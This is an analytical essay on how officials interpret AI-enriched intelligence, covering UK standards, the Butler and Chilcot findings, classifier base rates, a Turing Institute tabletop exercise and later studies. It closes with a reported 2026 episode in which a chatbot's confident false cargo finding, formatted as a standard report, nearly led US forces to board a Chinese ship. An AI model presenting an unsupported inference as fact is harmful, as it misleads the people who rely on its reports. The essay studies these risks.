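# How policymakers interpret intelligence labelled as AI-enriched

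## AI-enriched intelligence and what a policymaker sees of it

Governments base many decisions about war, diplomacy and public safety on intelligence assessments, which are short written judgements in which analysts say what they think is happening or about to happen, and how sure they are. Some of this work uses machine learning. Software translates foreign speech, identifies objects in images and sorts more data than any team of analysts could read, and large language models (the systems behind chatbots) can summarise long documents.

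AI-enriched intelligence means insights that derive wholly or partly from machine learning or generative AI. The term comes from *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study that the Alan Turing Institute carried out for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for ministers. Policymakers, meaning ministers, senior officials and anyone else whose decision rests on an assessment, rarely see the raw material and may never learn that a machine handled it. Few experiments have tested how real policymakers react when they do learn of it. Britain is a convenient case to follow because it publishes fairly detailed rules for its analysts, but the rules govern what analysts write, and we can learn little from them about what readers take in.

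### From collection to the page

Suppose a minister wants to know whether a hostile state is buying parts for a missile programme through front companies. Hughes and colleagues divide intelligence work into tasking, collection, all-source assessment and dissemination, though they note that in practice these happen at the same time. The minister's question is the tasking. An agency then collects the export records of 10,000 consignments of machine tools. Translation software turns the invoices into English, and a classifier (a program trained on past cases to sort items into categories) flags some consignments, including a crate of lathes, as probable covert purchases.

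Two AI programs have already processed the intelligence, the second working on the output of the first. Hughes and colleagues warn that errors can build up in such chains in unforeseen ways. The flag on the lathes now goes to all-source analysts, who form a judgement from every kind of information available, secret and open. They may also use AI, perhaps a language model that summarises the file on the front company. The analyst is still responsible for working out how much weight to give the flag.

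For that, the analyst needs to know the classifier's error rates, where its training data came from and who built it. The minister gets almost none of this detail. Hughes and colleagues propose a process they call dimensionality reduction. Analysts first reduce the technical measures to two, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time. They then combine these into a single rating of "statistical confidence", which helps them choose the words of the assessment. The proposal resembles what British analysts already do with other sources. One official told the researchers that a report has "gone wrong" if reading it takes any skill.

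The minister reads a sentence or two about the crate of lathes. The analyst might write only that the consignment is likely to be bound for the missile programme, or might add, "This judgement draws on AI-enriched intelligence." That addition is an AI label, a statement to the reader that AI had a part in producing the report or finding. Or the analyst might write that the classifier also flags about one in twenty innocent consignments. That is a caveat, a statement of what limits a finding, such as its error rate, its sources or analysts' confidence in it. A label alone is a poor substitute for a caveat, since the reader learns that AI was involved but not how often it errs.

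Analysts have considerable freedom over which version to send. In Britain, the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets the standards for a profession of more than 1,700 analysts, by the Joint Intelligence Organisation's count. Under PHIA's Common Analytical Standards (2025), analysts should keep a fully referenced version of each product for audit and record their methods, but they only "may" mention those methods to the reader. They should also tell the reader which sources matter most to the key judgements, a rule that arguably covers a classifier on which a whole judgement depends. However, the standards do not mention AI, and an analyst could follow them and still send the minister a page that does not mention the classifier.

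### How likely, and how sure

British assessments express doubt on two scales, likelihood and confidence, which readers can easily confuse. Both appear in this sentence: "It is likely that the consignment is bound for the missile programme, but our confidence is low, because the judgement rests on a classifier's flag and one intercepted message that we cannot date."

"Likely" is a term from the Probability Yardstick, a scale that ties ordinary words to ranges of probability. Defence Intelligence developed a first version in the early 2000s, according to a UK government news story, and analysts across government now use an updated one. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives these ranges:

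| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts express likelihood in words rather than figures because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and "55%" would look more exact than it is. A classifier, however, produces figures, often to several decimal places, and it is tempting to translate a score of 0.9 directly into "highly likely".

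"Low" belongs to the other scale, analytical confidence, which rates the soundness of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement rather than the probability of the event. Analysts rate confidence high, moderate or low based on the information they had, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They then briefly state why doubt remains and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. An improbable event can still be judged with high confidence. For example, a fair die is "highly unlikely" to land on a six on the next roll, at about 17%, and anyone who has tested the die can be highly confident in that judgement. The event in the lathe example is more likely than not, but the evidence is weak enough that one new report could overturn the judgement.

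### Butler and Chilcot

British officials insist on all this because of Iraq. In September 2002 Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction to make the case for action. The dossier drew on the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), the senior body that agrees assessments for ministers. After the invasion of 2003 searchers found no significant stockpiles, and a committee under Lord Butler examined the intelligence and reported in July 2004.

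The UK government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005) reprints the main conclusions of Butler's committee with ministers' answers. The committee judged it "a serious weakness" that the dossier did not make the JIC's warnings about the limits of its intelligence clear enough. It also criticised the decision to publish the dossier in the JIC's name. With the JIC's authority behind the dossier, "more weight was placed on the intelligence than it could bear". Readers may have come away believing that there was "fuller and firmer intelligence" than existed, as the committee put it (quoted in PBS, 2004), and Blair may have strengthened that impression by calling the dossier "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

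Butler recommended that the JIC state significant limitations alongside its key judgements. In response, the UK government added an "Assessment Base" box to JIC assessments to show how much secret and other information each one was based on. It also circulated a confidential guide reminding readers that intelligence has limits, and created the post that became PHIA.

The Iraq Inquiry under Sir John Chilcot, which reported in 2016, examined the same subject with more time and more documents. It found that the JIC's assessments used careful language, but that officials turned them into briefing material that "conveyed certainty without acknowledging the limitations of the intelligence". Chilcot also faulted the JIC for not telling Blair that the intelligence had not established beyond doubt that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. When he presented the report, Chilcot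 said that ministers had put forward the judgements "with a certainty that was not justified", as Business Insider's *CHILCOT* recorded.

One of the inquiry's examples shows how a true statement can mislead when it lacks a caveat. The dossier included the claim that Iraq could build a nuclear weapon within one to two years if it obtained fissile material and other essential parts from abroad. It gave no indication of how likely Iraq was to obtain them. The inquiry's lessons for drafters include stating likelihood explicitly, describing accurately how robust the evidence is, and watching for suppositions that come to be treated as certain because they are repeated.

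Neither inquiry dealt with AI, and the dossier was written for Parliament and the public, not as a confidential briefing for a minister. How its caveats were lost is still relevant, because an analyst's doubts reach the decision-maker only if every rewrite along the way preserves them. Machine processing adds stages at the start of this process, and the analyst may not know all the uncertainties they introduce. The JIC's name gave the dossier more weight than its evidence could. Only a study of readers can establish whether the words "AI analysis" can do the same for a weak finding.

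### Trust, reliance and their failures

Trust here means how far readers say they believe a source when asked, and reliance means how far their decisions follow its advice. The two can differ. An official may say they deeply distrust the classifier but still have the crate opened, because opening it takes little effort. Another may call the system excellent but refuse to act until a human source agrees. A survey would record only what these officials say, but their decisions matter more for security policy.

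Policymakers' trust should rise and fall with the reliability of the source, so more trust is not always better. Automation bias is following a machine's output when other evidence should have led the reader to reject it. Hughes and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an early AI-enriched report of an imminent attack continues to influence decision-makers' view of the threat after human analysts have judged the risk to be lower. The opposite failure, algorithm aversion, is giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm, even when it is at least as accurate as a person's. In a similar hypothetical example from the same study, decision-makers disregard one AI system because a different one has just failed in public.

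### What a flag is worth

We can say that a reader trusts a finding too much or too little only if we know how much trust it deserves. For the lathes, we can calculate this. Suppose 2% of the 10,000 consignments are bound for the missile programme. The classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

Of the 200 real cases, then, it flags 180. Of the 9,800 innocent ones it flags 490.

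| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound for the programme | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Innocent | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The crate of lathes is one of 670 flagged consignments, of which 180 are real, so the chance that the flag is right is 180 ÷ 670, or about 27%. That is "unlikely" on the Yardstick, so an analyst with only the flag should not write "likely". The flag is still useful, because it raises the probability from 2% to 27%, and a consignment without a flag has only about a 0.2% chance of being real.

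A minister who hears that the classifier is "90% accurate" will probably think that a flag has a 90% chance of being right. The 90% is the classifier's recall, the share of real cases that it catches. The minister needs its precision, the share of flags that are correct. Innocent consignments outnumber real cases by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are real cases. Accuracy in the strict sense, the share of all 10,000 consignments that the classifier sorts correctly, doesn't help either, because it is about 95%, while a program that never flagged anything would score 98%.

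Precision can also mislead if it is measured on test data where real cases are more common than they are in use. If the developers had tested the classifier on equal numbers of real and innocent consignments, they would have measured a precision of about 95%, with the same error rates. In use, the figure falls to 27% because real cases are rare. Error rates also change over time. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning models degraded in 91% of cases as the data they were applied to drifted away from their training data.

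Suppose the agency also has an intercepted message between the front company and the missile programme, and that such a message is ten times more likely to exist if the consignment is real than if it is innocent. Before the message, the odds were 180 to 490. Multiplying the first number by ten gives 1,800 to 490, which is a probability of about 79% (1,800 ÷ 2,290), just short of "highly likely". This is corroboration, meaning support for a finding from a source that does not depend on the first. The gain depends on that independence. If the second source is an official who read about the flag and repeated it, the multiplier is one and the probability stays at 27%, however many reports seem to agree. A second classifier trained on the same data would raise the probability, but by less than an independent source would, because it would tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

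Evidence can also lower the odds. If an inspector's report is ten times more likely when the crate is harmless, the odds drop to 180 to 4,900, or a probability of about 3.5%. A minister who still believed the flag would be showing automation bias. A minister who would go from 2% to 27% on a customs officer's tip, but only to 10% on a flag from a classifier with the same track record, would be showing algorithm aversion. These figures don't settle what the minister should do, because a 27% chance amply justifies opening a crate but comes nowhere near justifying bombing a factory.

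### Measuring what the label does

If a group of officials read the page about the lathes, with its AI label and no corroboration, and put the probability at 60% on average, their estimate would be far too high. This error alone wouldn't show that the label misled them, because they might have made the same mistake about a human analyst's tip or any report with "90%" in it.

To isolate the label's effect, a researcher has to randomly assign some readers to a second group that sees the same text without the label. If the second group's average is 70%, the label lowered belief by ten points and brought readers closer to the correct 27%. If the page had also reported the independent message, the correct figure would be 79%, and the same ten-point drop would have taken readers further from it. A study therefore needs to test the label on both weak and strong intelligence findings to show whether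 it improves judgement or merely makes readers warier of everything.

The two texts must differ only in the label. If the labelled page also gives an error rate, the researcher has tested a label and a caveat together and cannot tell which one affected readers. The researcher can measure the effect of disclosure by leaving the origin of the unlabelled page unstated, or test whether readers treat people and machines differently by crediting that page to a human analyst. Because trust and reliance can differ, the researcher should ask both groups how far they believe the finding and what they would do about the crate.

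## The Turing Institute's exercise with senior British officials

In January 2024, Hughes and colleagues gave 16 senior officials from British government departments and agencies assessments that supposedly drew on AI, and observed how they reached decisions. No second group read the same assessments without the AI element, so the exercise cannot isolate the effect of an AI label. It is still worth close study because researchers rarely get to watch officials this senior handle an intelligence finding.

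### Design

The exercise came at the end of a seven-month project that began in June 2023. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, the part of the Turing Institute that studies security policy, first reviewed published research on trust in AI. It then held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials. Many of them produce assessments, but the 16 officials in the exercise took part as readers.

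A tabletop exercise is a structured discussion of an invented crisis. This one concerned the security of an election, and its findings came from a fictitious but technically plausible classifier. The researchers wanted to know how much technical detail officials needed to trust such findings in a high-stakes decision, and what else would raise their confidence. A technical expert was in the room to answer questions.

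The study's term for its readers, "strategic decision-makers", covers both ministers and the most senior civil servants, but Hughes and colleagues describe the 16 only as senior officials. Ministers might react differently, because they usually have less time to read and more to lose politically.

The study does not describe what the classifier had found, so the following example is invented. Ten days before a general election, a classifier flags 400 social media accounts as the work of a single hidden operator. The accounts have been telling voters that their polling stations have closed. Officials can ignore the flag, open an inquiry or publicly accuse a foreign government.

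### How the officials responded

Busy readers normally take the confidence rating on an assessment at face value, because they trust the checks behind it. The officials did not extend this trust to AI-enriched findings, and questioned them much more closely than is typical for other intelligence. A minority wanted technical detail, such as how analysts had used the system before, how experts had evaluated the models and how developers had trained them. All the officials were uncomfortable with models whose reasoning a person cannot follow. One said they could not make a policy decision "without prior expert discussion and assurance about the model".

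The officials generally had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than to determine their causes. In the invented case, they would more readily accept that the 400 accounts share an operator than that the accounts caused turnout to fall. Hughes and colleagues do not report the officials' reasons, but a good reason would be that the causal claim has no comparable error rate. Developers can test a classifier on thousands of accounts whose operators they already know and count its mistakes, but nobody has records of thousands of elections in which the cause of a fall in turnout is certain. Human analysts face the same difficulty, and the exercise did not establish whether the officials would have trusted a person's causal explanation more.

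The officials were more willing to trust an AI-enriched finding if other intelligence corroborated it, and they wanted that intelligence to be interpretable, meaning that a person could follow the reasoning behind it. But interpretable intelligence is not necessarily independent, so this is not quite the right test. An official who relies on it might be reassured by an allied report that merely repeats the flag, and dismiss a second opaque model that used different data, such as payment records instead of posts.

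The officials saw an AI-enriched finding as a good reason to start an inquiry and a guide to what information to gather next. They did not consider it enough to justify high-stakes action without other support.

The officials' technical knowledge varied widely. Those who knew about AI led the conversation, and the others could not take part in some of it. One official, who admitted to knowing very little about AI, said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." The official had no means of judging the classifier and so reached no judgement, which is different from distrusting it. In a real crisis, the false messages about polling stations would keep spreading in the meantime.

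Some of the officials' unease about the classifier may have been about statistics rather than AI. Hughes and colleagues point to Britain's Covid-19 inquiry, which heard that Boris Johnson, the Prime Minister during the pandemic, struggled to understand key terms, statistics and graphs. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, said advisers elsewhere in Europe had complained that their own leaders had similar trouble understanding science.

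Research participants in the wider project generally agreed that most final reports need only state that AI was used, because the analyst has already allowed for the model's limitations. But the officials in the exercise, who had a serious decision to make, wanted to be told much more. The two views are compatible if a bare label is enough for routine reports but not for urgent ones. People who write assessments may also underestimate what a worried reader will ask.

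### Sound caution or algorithm aversion?

Whether the officials were right to be so cautious depends on how reliable the classifier was. Hughes and colleagues do not publish error rates for the fictitious classifier, so we cannot calculate how much trust its findings deserved, but we can still ask whether each response makes sense in principle.

It makes sense to investigate on evidence that is too weak to act on. Suppose that falsely accusing a foreign government would do nine times as much harm as failing to accuse a guilty one. An accusation is then justified only if the probability of guilt is above 90%, because at that point a 10% risk of the larger harm balances a 90% risk of the smaller. Suppose also that an unnecessary inquiry does a twentieth of the harm of failing to investigate a real operation. An inquiry is then worthwhile at any probability above about 5%. A flag with a 27%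 chance of being right, like the one on the crate of lathes, easily justifies an inquiry but is far too weak to justify an accusation. The same would be true of a tip from a human source with the same record, so the officials' restraint doesn't in itself show aversion to AI.

Their questions about the model's record were also reasonable, because an official who doesn't know the false-alarm rate cannot tell whether a flag is probably right or very probably wrong. The 27% depended on a false-alarm rate of 5%. At a rate of 1%, the flag would have had a 65% chance of being right, and at 20%, only an 8% chance.

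Established sources also go through an assurance process, in which trained people validate them, challenge the conclusions and check the quality of the work. According to Hughes and colleagues, the British government had no formally agreed minimum technical standards or accreditation process for its AI systems. They write that officials had more confidence in AI on events than on causes "in the absence of a robust assurance process". On this reading, the officials were cautious partly because of a lack of testing, and would become less cautious once the systems had been tested.

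The officials' discomfort with opaque models is harder to defend, because a model that nobody can interpret may still have an excellent measured record, and a human analyst's clear explanation may be wrong. Hughes and colleagues cite research from many fields in which statistical tools reliably improved human decisions. Officials who rejected every opaque model, whatever its record, would give up accuracy for an explanation.

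A rule that no AI-enriched finding can justify action on its own has the same weakness. The accusation in the invented case passes its threshold at a probability of 95%. Holding back only because the finding came from a classifier would be algorithm aversion. The study does not report whether any error rate would have satisfied the officials.

Too much caution has drawbacks. Some patterns in very large datasets may be ones that only a machine can detect, and there may be no readable source to confirm them. Checking AI outputs by hand can also use up the time that AI saved, as Hughes and colleagues note. One of their interviewees warned of "intelligence failure" if analysts could not use AI to get through the growing volume of data. Time can also be short. With an election ten days away, an inquiry that takes a fortnight would finish too late.

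The officials' caution looks mostly reasonable, given that they were judging an unfamiliar system with no track record. The extra scrutiny hints that some algorithm aversion may have been involved too, but the exercise cannot separate that from reasonable caution. Separating the two would require attributing similar advice to a machine and to a person, as *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) did with cadets at the United States Military Academy.

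### Limits of the exercise

Hughes and colleagues report that AI-enriched findings drew more scrutiny than other sources typically do in government. They did not measure how the same 16 people would have treated a human agent's report in the exercise. The format may also have encouraged questions, because the researchers framed the discussion around the classifier's outputs, and people invited to discuss a classifier are likely to ask how it works.

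Sixteen people in one room also provide less evidence than 16 separate interviews. If 16 randomly chosen officials had each said in private that opaque models made them uncomfortable, we could be fairly confident that at least four in five of all such officials felt the same way. But these 16 talked together, and some may have gone along with colleagues who sounded well informed. The study in effect observed a single conversation, and if different people had led it, the group might have been more relaxed about the classifier, or more alarmed. The study also uses terms such as "a minority" and "generally" without giving counts, so it is hard to tell how divided the officials were.

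The scenario could also have affected how the officials responded. British civil servants have to stay politically neutral, and one who intervenes in an election on weak evidence risks being accused of partisanship. The officials may have been wary partly for that reason, whatever the source of the finding. A warning of a missile attack might have produced a different response.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the officials may have behaved differently because they knew they were being observed, which is known as the Hawthorne effect. If so, it most likely made them more cautious, though that is my guess rather than a finding.

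Asking for more evidence makes a good impression on colleagues and researchers, and it has no downside in an exercise, because the election is imaginary and waiting doesn't use up time before a real vote.

One interviewee warned of the opposite error, that detailed information about a tool could lead decision-makers to give the tool more weight and discard other sources. The officials in the exercise showed no sign of this, but the researchers did not compare them with officials who had not received the detail, so the warning remains untested.

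The exercise is also nearly three years old. ChatGPT had been public for only 14 months at the time, and probably few senior officials used a chatbot every day. By May 2026, 74% of British consumers had recently used AI, according to EY's *UK embraces AI at scale* (2026), a consultancy survey that did not cover officials. The armed forces have changed their habits too. In 2025 a British course for mid-career officers challenged its members to explore language models in their research. The Defence Academy's *Advanced Command and Staff Course symposium explores key defence concepts* calls this a departure from previous years.

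Hughes and colleagues expected officials to ask for less assurance as AI became familiar. If that has happened, officials' trust may have risen for reasons unrelated to how accurate any intelligence system is. An official who drafts emails with a chatbot does not learn how often a classifier misidentifies social media accounts.َWidespread use also does not necessarily lead to widespread acceptance, since only 14% of consumers in the EY survey were comfortable with fully autonomous AI.

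The technology has also changed. A classifier produces a category or a score, which readily prompts people to ask how it was reached. A language model can write a full explanation, including causes, in confident prose. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. The warning is not an experimental result, and it concerns analysts, not the officials they write for. Still, officials who doubted that a classifier could account for causes might be less doubtful about a language model's well-written explanation.

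### Later studies of senior readers

Two newer Turing Institute studies cover related subjects. *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) draws on interviews with defence practitioners, legal experts and others to examine AI in battlefield command. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) examines what limits the supply of AI assurance and the demand for it. This is the kind of testing the officials wanted, but the study does not cover how officials respond to it.

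*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior German, Dutch and French policymakers. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members during a crisis that AI had helped to cause. They were managing a threat from AI, which is a different task from deciding whether to believe a finding that AI helped to produce.

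American research comes closer to the question of trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In this conjoint experiment, each officer rated their trust in nine versions of a military AI system. The versions varied at random in purpose, precision, autonomy and six other features, so that the effect of each feature on trust could be measured. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for systems with the highest precision and 0.59 for those with the lowest. It averaged 0.68 when humans shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous.

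These officers trusted AI more when it was more accurate, as calibrated trust should work, and more for collecting intelligence than for carrying out strikes, so they did not reject it wholesale. Lushenko also cites research by Miron and colleagues (2025), who found that senior British officers weighed largely similar factors. But the American officers were rating imaginary technology in a large war, not reading an assessment, and no version attributed the same work to a human. The results suggest that senior readers would respond to an error rate if they were given one, but they don't show how those readers would respond to an AI label.

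A more recent survey found that practitioners still disagree about how far to trust AI's conclusions. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security specialists between April and July 2026, 87% of whom were current or former US government employees. Sixty-one percent chose intelligence analysis and threat prediction as a military opportunity for AI, making it the second most common choice. In written answers, some expected AI to combine sources in ways "far beyond the capabilities of humans", while others insisted that a human analyst would have to check the results. Respondents also complained that government had no independent capacity to test AI systems, a concern similar to the British officials' request for authoritative statements about particular models.

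Respondents also thought the gap in technical knowledge had still not closed. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a summary by the think tank that ran the survey, quotes complaints about a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials". These are opinions about colleagues, and a survey of opinions cannot show how officials use a finding when making a decision.

*Finding Deepfakes* (Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a teaching exercise held at the US National Defense University in September 2023 for military officers and civilian officials on their way to more senior posts. For 90 minutes, the students played a team at an intelligence agency whose analysts had used a fictional AI tool, FakeFinder, to judge whether a politically explosive video was genuine. The team then received an allegation that the tool was faulty. The designers based the allegation on real tests, in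 which one detection model was six times more likely to label a genuine video as fake if it showed an East Asian face than if it showed a white one.

Lisa Pagano-Wallace, an Air Force intelligence officer with 20 years' experience, played the senior analyst. She was "deeply suspicious" of FakeFinder, tried to keep the team's confidence in its result at medium or low, and wanted to give human analysts time to check the video. In the scenario, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan then became imminent. After a heated debate about the risk of not reporting the video, the team went ahead with the intelligence. The intelligence was wrong, and the president's senior adviser in the scenario rebuked the team.

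The designers built the session around a flawed tool, and Brennan and colleagues include only two students' accounts, so the outcome is weak evidence of how often officers make this mistake. It does illustrate how pressure can lead a group to rely on a tool despite distrust. An experienced officer openly distrusted the tool, but the group relied on it anyway once delay seemed dangerous. The British officials set their threshold for high-stakes action in a discussion where waiting had no real consequences, and they might not keep to it in a crisis.

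## The false report about a Chinese ship, 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American commanders faced a real version of the FakeFinder problem. They received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked into the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Unlike the students at the National Defense University, who knew that their finding came from an AI tool, the commanders apparently did not know that AI had contributed to the report.

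Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Almost everything publicly known about it comes from their unnamed sources.

### What CNN's sources described

The claims in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) rest on different numbers of sources. Four people familiar with the episode said the military planned to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another person said military planes were in the air. A single source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The remark about war is that person's guess at how China would have reacted. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* makes a more cautious prediction,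 that a boarding would have caused a serious diplomatic incident, which could have led to a wider conflict in the wrong circumstances.

The error began when an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to the CNN text in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), the chatbot "fused together" open sources and secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals), and falsely answered that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to write up the answer as a standard intelligence report, which circulated widely within the military. Just before the planned boarding, officials examined the report more closely, discovered the error and the use of AI, and stopped the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive.

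The many other outlets that ran the story were repeating CNN, so they do not corroborate it. Some also changed details. CNN reported that a special operations analyst wrote the report and that officials later discovered AI had helped produce it. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, published within a day, attributes the discovery to the analyst. Outlets also disagree about where the analyst worked. Raw Story places the analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, while Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) places the analyst at Special Operations Command, working with manifest information from the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii.

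The analyst's location matters because US Central Command is responsible for American forces in the Middle East. If the report came from the Pacific command, many of its readers had probably never met the analyst and had little besides its text to judge it by.

The US government has not confirmed the story. A Defense Department official told the Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning", as Ornedo (2026) reported in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*. This is standard policy, so the lack of a denial is little evidence either way. Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, whose account appeared in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Neither AFP nor The Maritime Executive mentions an official inquiry into the episode,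 although the military could be holding one in secret. Ynet mentions a congressional investigation, but it concerns F-35 fighter parts that ended up in Hong Kong.

I find the outline of the story credible because several people described the same operation in detail. But the sources may have had a motive for talking. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had been pushing AI into almost every part of the military since January, and officials who thought this reckless would have wanted the public to hear about the ship.

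### What readers saw at each step

The report itself is secret, so the right-hand column of this table is partly inference.

| Step | What happened | What a reader of the report could see |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The analyst asks a chatbot about the manifest | Probably nothing |
| Answer | The chatbot combines open and secret sources and misidentifies the cargo | The false finding, and perhaps the kinds of source behind it |
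| Formatting | The analyst uses AI to write a standard report | A report that looks like any other |
| Circulation | The report spreads across the military | The same finding, perhaps repeated by colleagues |
| Late check | Officials examine how the analyst produced the report | The use of AI, and the error |

An invented example shows how much can disappear between the first row and the third. Suppose the manifest lists vacuum pumps, which are used in both factories that freeze-dry food and uranium enrichment plants. The analyst asks the chatbot what the pumps might be for, and it answers that they are "consistent with" a uranium enrichment programme, which is true of any shipment of vacuum pumps. The analyst then asks for a report in the standard form, which opens with a key finding, and the chatbot writes, "The vessel is transporting components of a nuclear weapons programme." The report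 presents a possibility as a fact, without any new evidence.

We don't know whether the real chatbot hedged its answer. It may have stated the falsehood outright, in which case no caveats were lost in formatting. Either way, the commanders received only the final version.

The sources could also have misled a careful reader. Suppose the report cited an intercepted message and a public shipping record, both genuine. A commander's staff could have confirmed that both existed and felt reassured. But the message might have concerned only the ship's route, and the record only its owner. The claim about the cargo would then have rested entirely on the chatbot's inference, even though the report appeared to offer two kinds of evidence for it.

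### Authority borrowed from the format

The finished report had "the appearance of a conventional intelligence product" (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). According to Ynet, military decision-makers are used to treating the standard format as reliable.

They have a good reason to treat it that way. Writing a report in the proper form used to take a trained person some time, and an organisation that trains people to write such reports usually also has someone check them. A report in that format had therefore usually been checked, though the format never proved it. A language model can now put any text into that format in seconds, whether or not anyone has checked the facts.

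Some invented figures show why readers may be slow to notice. If analysts produce 1,000 findings, half of them correct, and reviewers approve 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, readers receive 450 correct reports and 50 wrong ones. They learn from experience that a report in the standard format is right 90% of the time.

Now suppose that analysts use AI to format 100 of the 1,000 findings and send them out without review. Half of these are wrong. The other 900 go through review as before, which yields 405 correct reports and 45 wrong ones. Readers now receive 550 reports, of which 455, or about 83%, are correct. Few readers would notice the fall from 90%, but the unreviewed reports account for 50 of the 95 errors. A commander who assumes that an unreviewed report has the usual 90% chance of being correct is trusting it too much, because the chance is only 50%.

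If the report had no AI label, the commanders trusted it because it looked like the work of a human analyst in a system with human checks. This differs from the worry that readers will believe a finding because a machine produced it. The Iraq dossier similarly gained credibility from the Joint Intelligence Committee's name, but in that case the committee had agreed to the use of its name.

A report's format can also help preserve uncertainty. In a British assessment, for example, an empty "Assessment Base" box would have stood out. Required lines for confidence and sources might have made the American analyst stop and think. But a language model asked to complete a form will usually fill in every box, and a fluent sentence in the confidence box looks the same whether or not anyone has assessed the evidence.

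### Speed and polish

*Judgment Under Tempo*, a 2026 essay by Edmondson in the CIA's journal, argues that digital systems are changing how analysts form judgements as well as how quickly they deliver them. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, writes that platforms which reward speed and legibility can gradually make it harder to sustain deep understanding and "epistemic restraint", which means not claiming more than the evidence supports. Edmondson thinks this happens without anyone intending it, because the system favours some kinds of work over others.

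For example, two analysts might receive the same manifest. One sends a clear identification of the cargo within ten minutes. The other replies that the goods have several possible uses and that a specialist needs a day to narrow them down. In a war, commanders will probably read and forward the clear answer. If they do so often enough, both analysts will learn to send clear answers, even though nobody has told them to hide their doubts.

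In the ship episode, AI combined the sources, drew the conclusion and laid out the result. Edmondson says digital systems have accelerated this kind of work, and one of CNN's sources, quoted by Ornedo, said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". Each of these steps once gave a person a chance to notice that the evidence did not fit. An analyst who copies a cargo description into a report by hand might wonder what the item is for, but one who asks a model to format a finished answer has less reason to reread the manifest.

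The episode still only partly supports the essay. Edmondson is concerned with slow pressures that rarely show up as immediate errors, whereas the false report was a dramatic error that officials caught before the boarding. The essay also argues about analysts and does not measure readers. Legibility is still valuable, because a commander with little time needs a report that is easy to understand. A clear sentence can also express doubt. "We do not know what the cargo is" is as legible as the false finding.

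### What is not public

The biggest gap for our purposes is that we don't know whether the report was marked as AI-assisted. Officials discovered the AI use only when they investigated further, which suggests that the report had no prominent label. But it could have had a line at the end that nobody read, or a code that the commanders didn't understand. The remedy depends on which of these happened, since a rule requiring labels would not help readers who had already overlooked one.

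According to CNN's sources, different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. Schuler notes that the Pentagon's general principles require military AI systems to be traceable. Officials did trace this finding back to the chatbot, but traceability only helps a reader who thinks to ask where a finding came from.

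CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so we can't tell how bad the mistake was. A tired human analyst might also confuse dual-use machinery with weapons parts, but mistaking furniture for weapons parts would suggest a much less reliable system. We also don't know whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so the distinction may matter less than it seems. The particular model would matter more, because error rates differ widely between models.

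We also don't know whether anyone reviewed the report before it went out, or why officials eventually examined it. If commanders always examine the intelligence behind a boarding before giving the final order, the system worked, though late. Launching aircraft while staff check a report can be sensible, because the aircraft can turn back but the ship may get away during the wait. If officials examined the report only because one of them happened to have doubts, the boarding came much closer to happening than it seems, and a similar false report might lead to one.

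The Maritime Executive adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before, but it does not say how many. Even with that number, we would not know how many AI-assisted reports were correct or how many errors nobody has caught. So we cannot use the episode to estimate how often AI-enriched intelligence is wrong, or whether it is wrong more often than other intelligence.

### Would a label have helped?

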